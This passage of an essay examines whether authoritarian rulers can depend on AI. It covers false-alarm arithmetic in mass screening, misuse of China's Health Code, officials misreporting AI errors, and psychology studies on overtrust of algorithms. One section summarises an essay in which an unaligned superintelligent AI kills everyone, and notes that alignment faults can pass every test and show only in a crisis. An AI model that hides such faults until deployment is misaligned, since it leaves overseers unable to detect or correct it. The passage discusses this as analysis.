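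The ruler could order officers to check every alarm, but according to the article, this would create a bottleneck and lose the speed that made AI attractive. The size of the bottleneck depends on how many alarms there are and how long each check takes. If each check takes an hour, 10,000 alarms would occupy about five full-time officers for a year. If a scan produced 10,000 new alarms every month, checking them would take about 60 officers. A police state with a million people to watch could probably staff that, but it would struggle if each check took a week.

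Human police would do worse than AI if they had to judge everyone. With the 70% accuracy from the earlier purge example, they would miss three of the ten dangerous people and accuse about 300,000 innocent ones. Police avoid this by starting from tips and known suspects. AI is also much more useful for that work than for screening everyone, as the article accepts. A ruler who compares AI fairly with human police may therefore use it despite thousands of false alarms, and the arithmetic is a stronger objection to screening everyone than to using AI in general.

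The article also argues that rulers keep changing the level of error they accept. They tighten controls at sensitive moments, provoke anger and then suddenly loosen them, a cycle the article calls "threshold whiplash". Its main example is China's Health Code, an app that gave people a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. A red code could confine someone at home, sometimes without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. After nearly three years of strict controls, protests broke out across the country in November 2022. The government dropped many of the restrictions on 7 December, while police detained or pressured some protesters.

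This is weak evidence about how much AI error the Chinese leadership would tolerate. Many protesters objected to the lockdowns themselves, which would have been just as strict if every code had been correct, and the economy was also suffering. But the leadership kept the system through years of complaints and then retreated within weeks of the protests, so its tolerance in any single year shouldn't be taken as a fixed standard. A ruler who seems relaxed about AI errors may not yet have been harmed by one.

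Local officials also misused the Health Code. When a bank scandal in Henan province left depositors without access to their money in 2022, officials there reportedly turned some depositors' codes red so that they could not travel to protest. The software did what its operators wanted, but from Beijing's point of view it failed because they had turned a national health system to their own use. The misuse damaged trust in the system across the country.

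### Would anyone tell the ruler about the faults?

These choices assume that the ruler knows how often his AI fails, but he usually has to ask people who have something to gain from the answer. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that local officials underreport trouble when the leadership wants stability and exaggerate threats when it wants vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems overstate the systems' reliability. The ruler may trust such claims more when they appear as neat figures from a computer than when they come from a governor.

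Suppose officials in a ministry made 50 serious errors a year, and the AI agents that replaced them make 100. In Pan and Chen's study, only 22% of complaints against a Chinese prefecture reached the province. If the ministry reports the same share of errors to the ruler, he hears of 11 by officials and 22 by AI agents. Both figures are far too low, but he can still tell that the agents make twice as many errors. If the minister wants credit for adopting AI, however, he may report all 50 of the officials' errors to justify the change and only 22 of the agents'. The ruler would then conclude that AI had cut errors by more than half.

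Officials who expect to lose their jobs have the opposite incentive. They may report every AI error and invent others, much as Soviet departments found reasons to object to OGAS. The ruler's view of AI will depend on which group he listens to. In the UAE, the assessment criteria favour people who report good news about AI, and the promise of retraining gives those who fear losing their jobs less reason to complain.

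tetraspace, in *Alignment to Evil*, takes this argument much further. The essay concerns superintelligent AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the world, and how an authoritarian might capture it. Aligning such a system is a very precise technical problem. If the people working on it bring the ruler gloomy news and he fires them for it, the problem remains unsolved and the AI kills everyone, including him. Admitting such a problem takes humility, which tetraspace expects to be harder for authoritarians than for people who simply want the best outcome.

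The essay also gives a counterexample. Stalin dismissed geneticists and backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics, so he failed to increase harvests. But he relied on nuclear physicists to build the Soviet atomic bomb.

The difference may lie partly in how easily experts could hide failure. A bomb test either produces a nuclear explosion or doesn't, so no official can report a dud as a success. Poor harvests have many causes, so Lysenko could blame the weather or sabotage. Alignment failures are more like poor harvests, because a model may pass every test and still have a fault that appears only in a crisis. But some faults in ordinary AI agents are hard to hide, like a failed bomb test. For example, if an agent stops paying pensions, the ruler will hear about it from pensioners.

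tetraspace suggests another way in which a bad ruler might get good engineers. People who want humanity to survive may see that if they refuse to work for him, he will hire someone less competent. They stay loyal to prevent a disaster, and their skill then gives him the power that they feared. If enough engineers reason like this, an autocrat's AI could be more reliable than his treatment of experts would lead us to expect. The essay offers no evidence on how many would.

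Rulers can also seek information that bypasses the ministry concerned. Since March 2022 China has required large platforms to file details of recommendation systems that could influence public opinion, and major updates can trigger a security review. But the filings include the companies' own assessments. Independent tests would be better, but until recently they were rare. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Developers had published safety reports for only about 31 of them (3.6%). Tencent has since become the first major Chinese AI company to publish independent evaluations of the most serious risks, in an 81-page report on its Hy4 model.

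A ruler could also reward people who find faults. If a minister got as much credit for reporting a serious AI error as for launching a new service, he would have less reason to hide the error. The reward would also give him a reason to report trivial errors or let some happen, but most rulers would prefer that to not being told about errors.

### When do people trust algorithms too much?

Even a ruler with accurate reports might misread them. Psychologists have found that people can trust algorithms too little or too much, depending on what they have seen and what they compare the algorithm with.

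*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* cites *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants could earn money by relying on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. They seem to have tolerated a person's errors more easily than a machine's.

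Logg, Minson and Moore found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People followed advice on a numerical estimate more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The participants had not seen the algorithm fail, which may explain much of the difference from the earlier study. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

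In an emergency, people may follow a machine even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead each of 26 people to a meeting room and then set off a smoke alarm. Half of them had seen the robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier. All 26 followed it when it pointed towards an unfamiliar exit, rather than leaving by the door they had come in through.

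People's trust in AI depends partly on how much they know about it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked them to identify an aircraft with help from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A ruler who has seen only a few impressive demonstrations may therefore be among the most likely to rely on AI too much.

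| What people had seen or faced | What they tended to do |
|---|---|
| The algorithm making mistakes in forecasts | Avoid it, even if it beat the human |
| Advice without a record of mistakes | Follow it more than a person's advice |
| An emergency with a robot guide | Follow it, even after it had performed badly |
| An identification task, with a little knowledge of AI | Rely on it too much |

These experiments apply only loosely to rulers. The participants were mostly ordinary people doing short tasks, and they risked at most losing a small sum or feeling anxious for a few minutes. None had thousands of subordinates with reasons to mislead them or risked losing control of a country. A ruler may also have advisers who understand AI much better than he does. He has survived in a dangerous job, which might have made him more suspicious than the average participant or more confident in his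 own judgement.

The main obstacle is that a ruler seldom sees the errors himself. In *Algorithm Aversion*, people lost confidence in a model because they watched it fail. If officials hide the failures, the ruler is more like the participants in *Algorithm Appreciation*, who received advice from an algorithm without seeing any record of its mistakes. He may trust his AI too much for years and then abandon it after one failure too public to conceal, even if it was still better than the officials it had replaced. Nobody has tested this on rulers, but China's sudden retreat from its pandemic controls shows how fast a government can change course once a failure is public.
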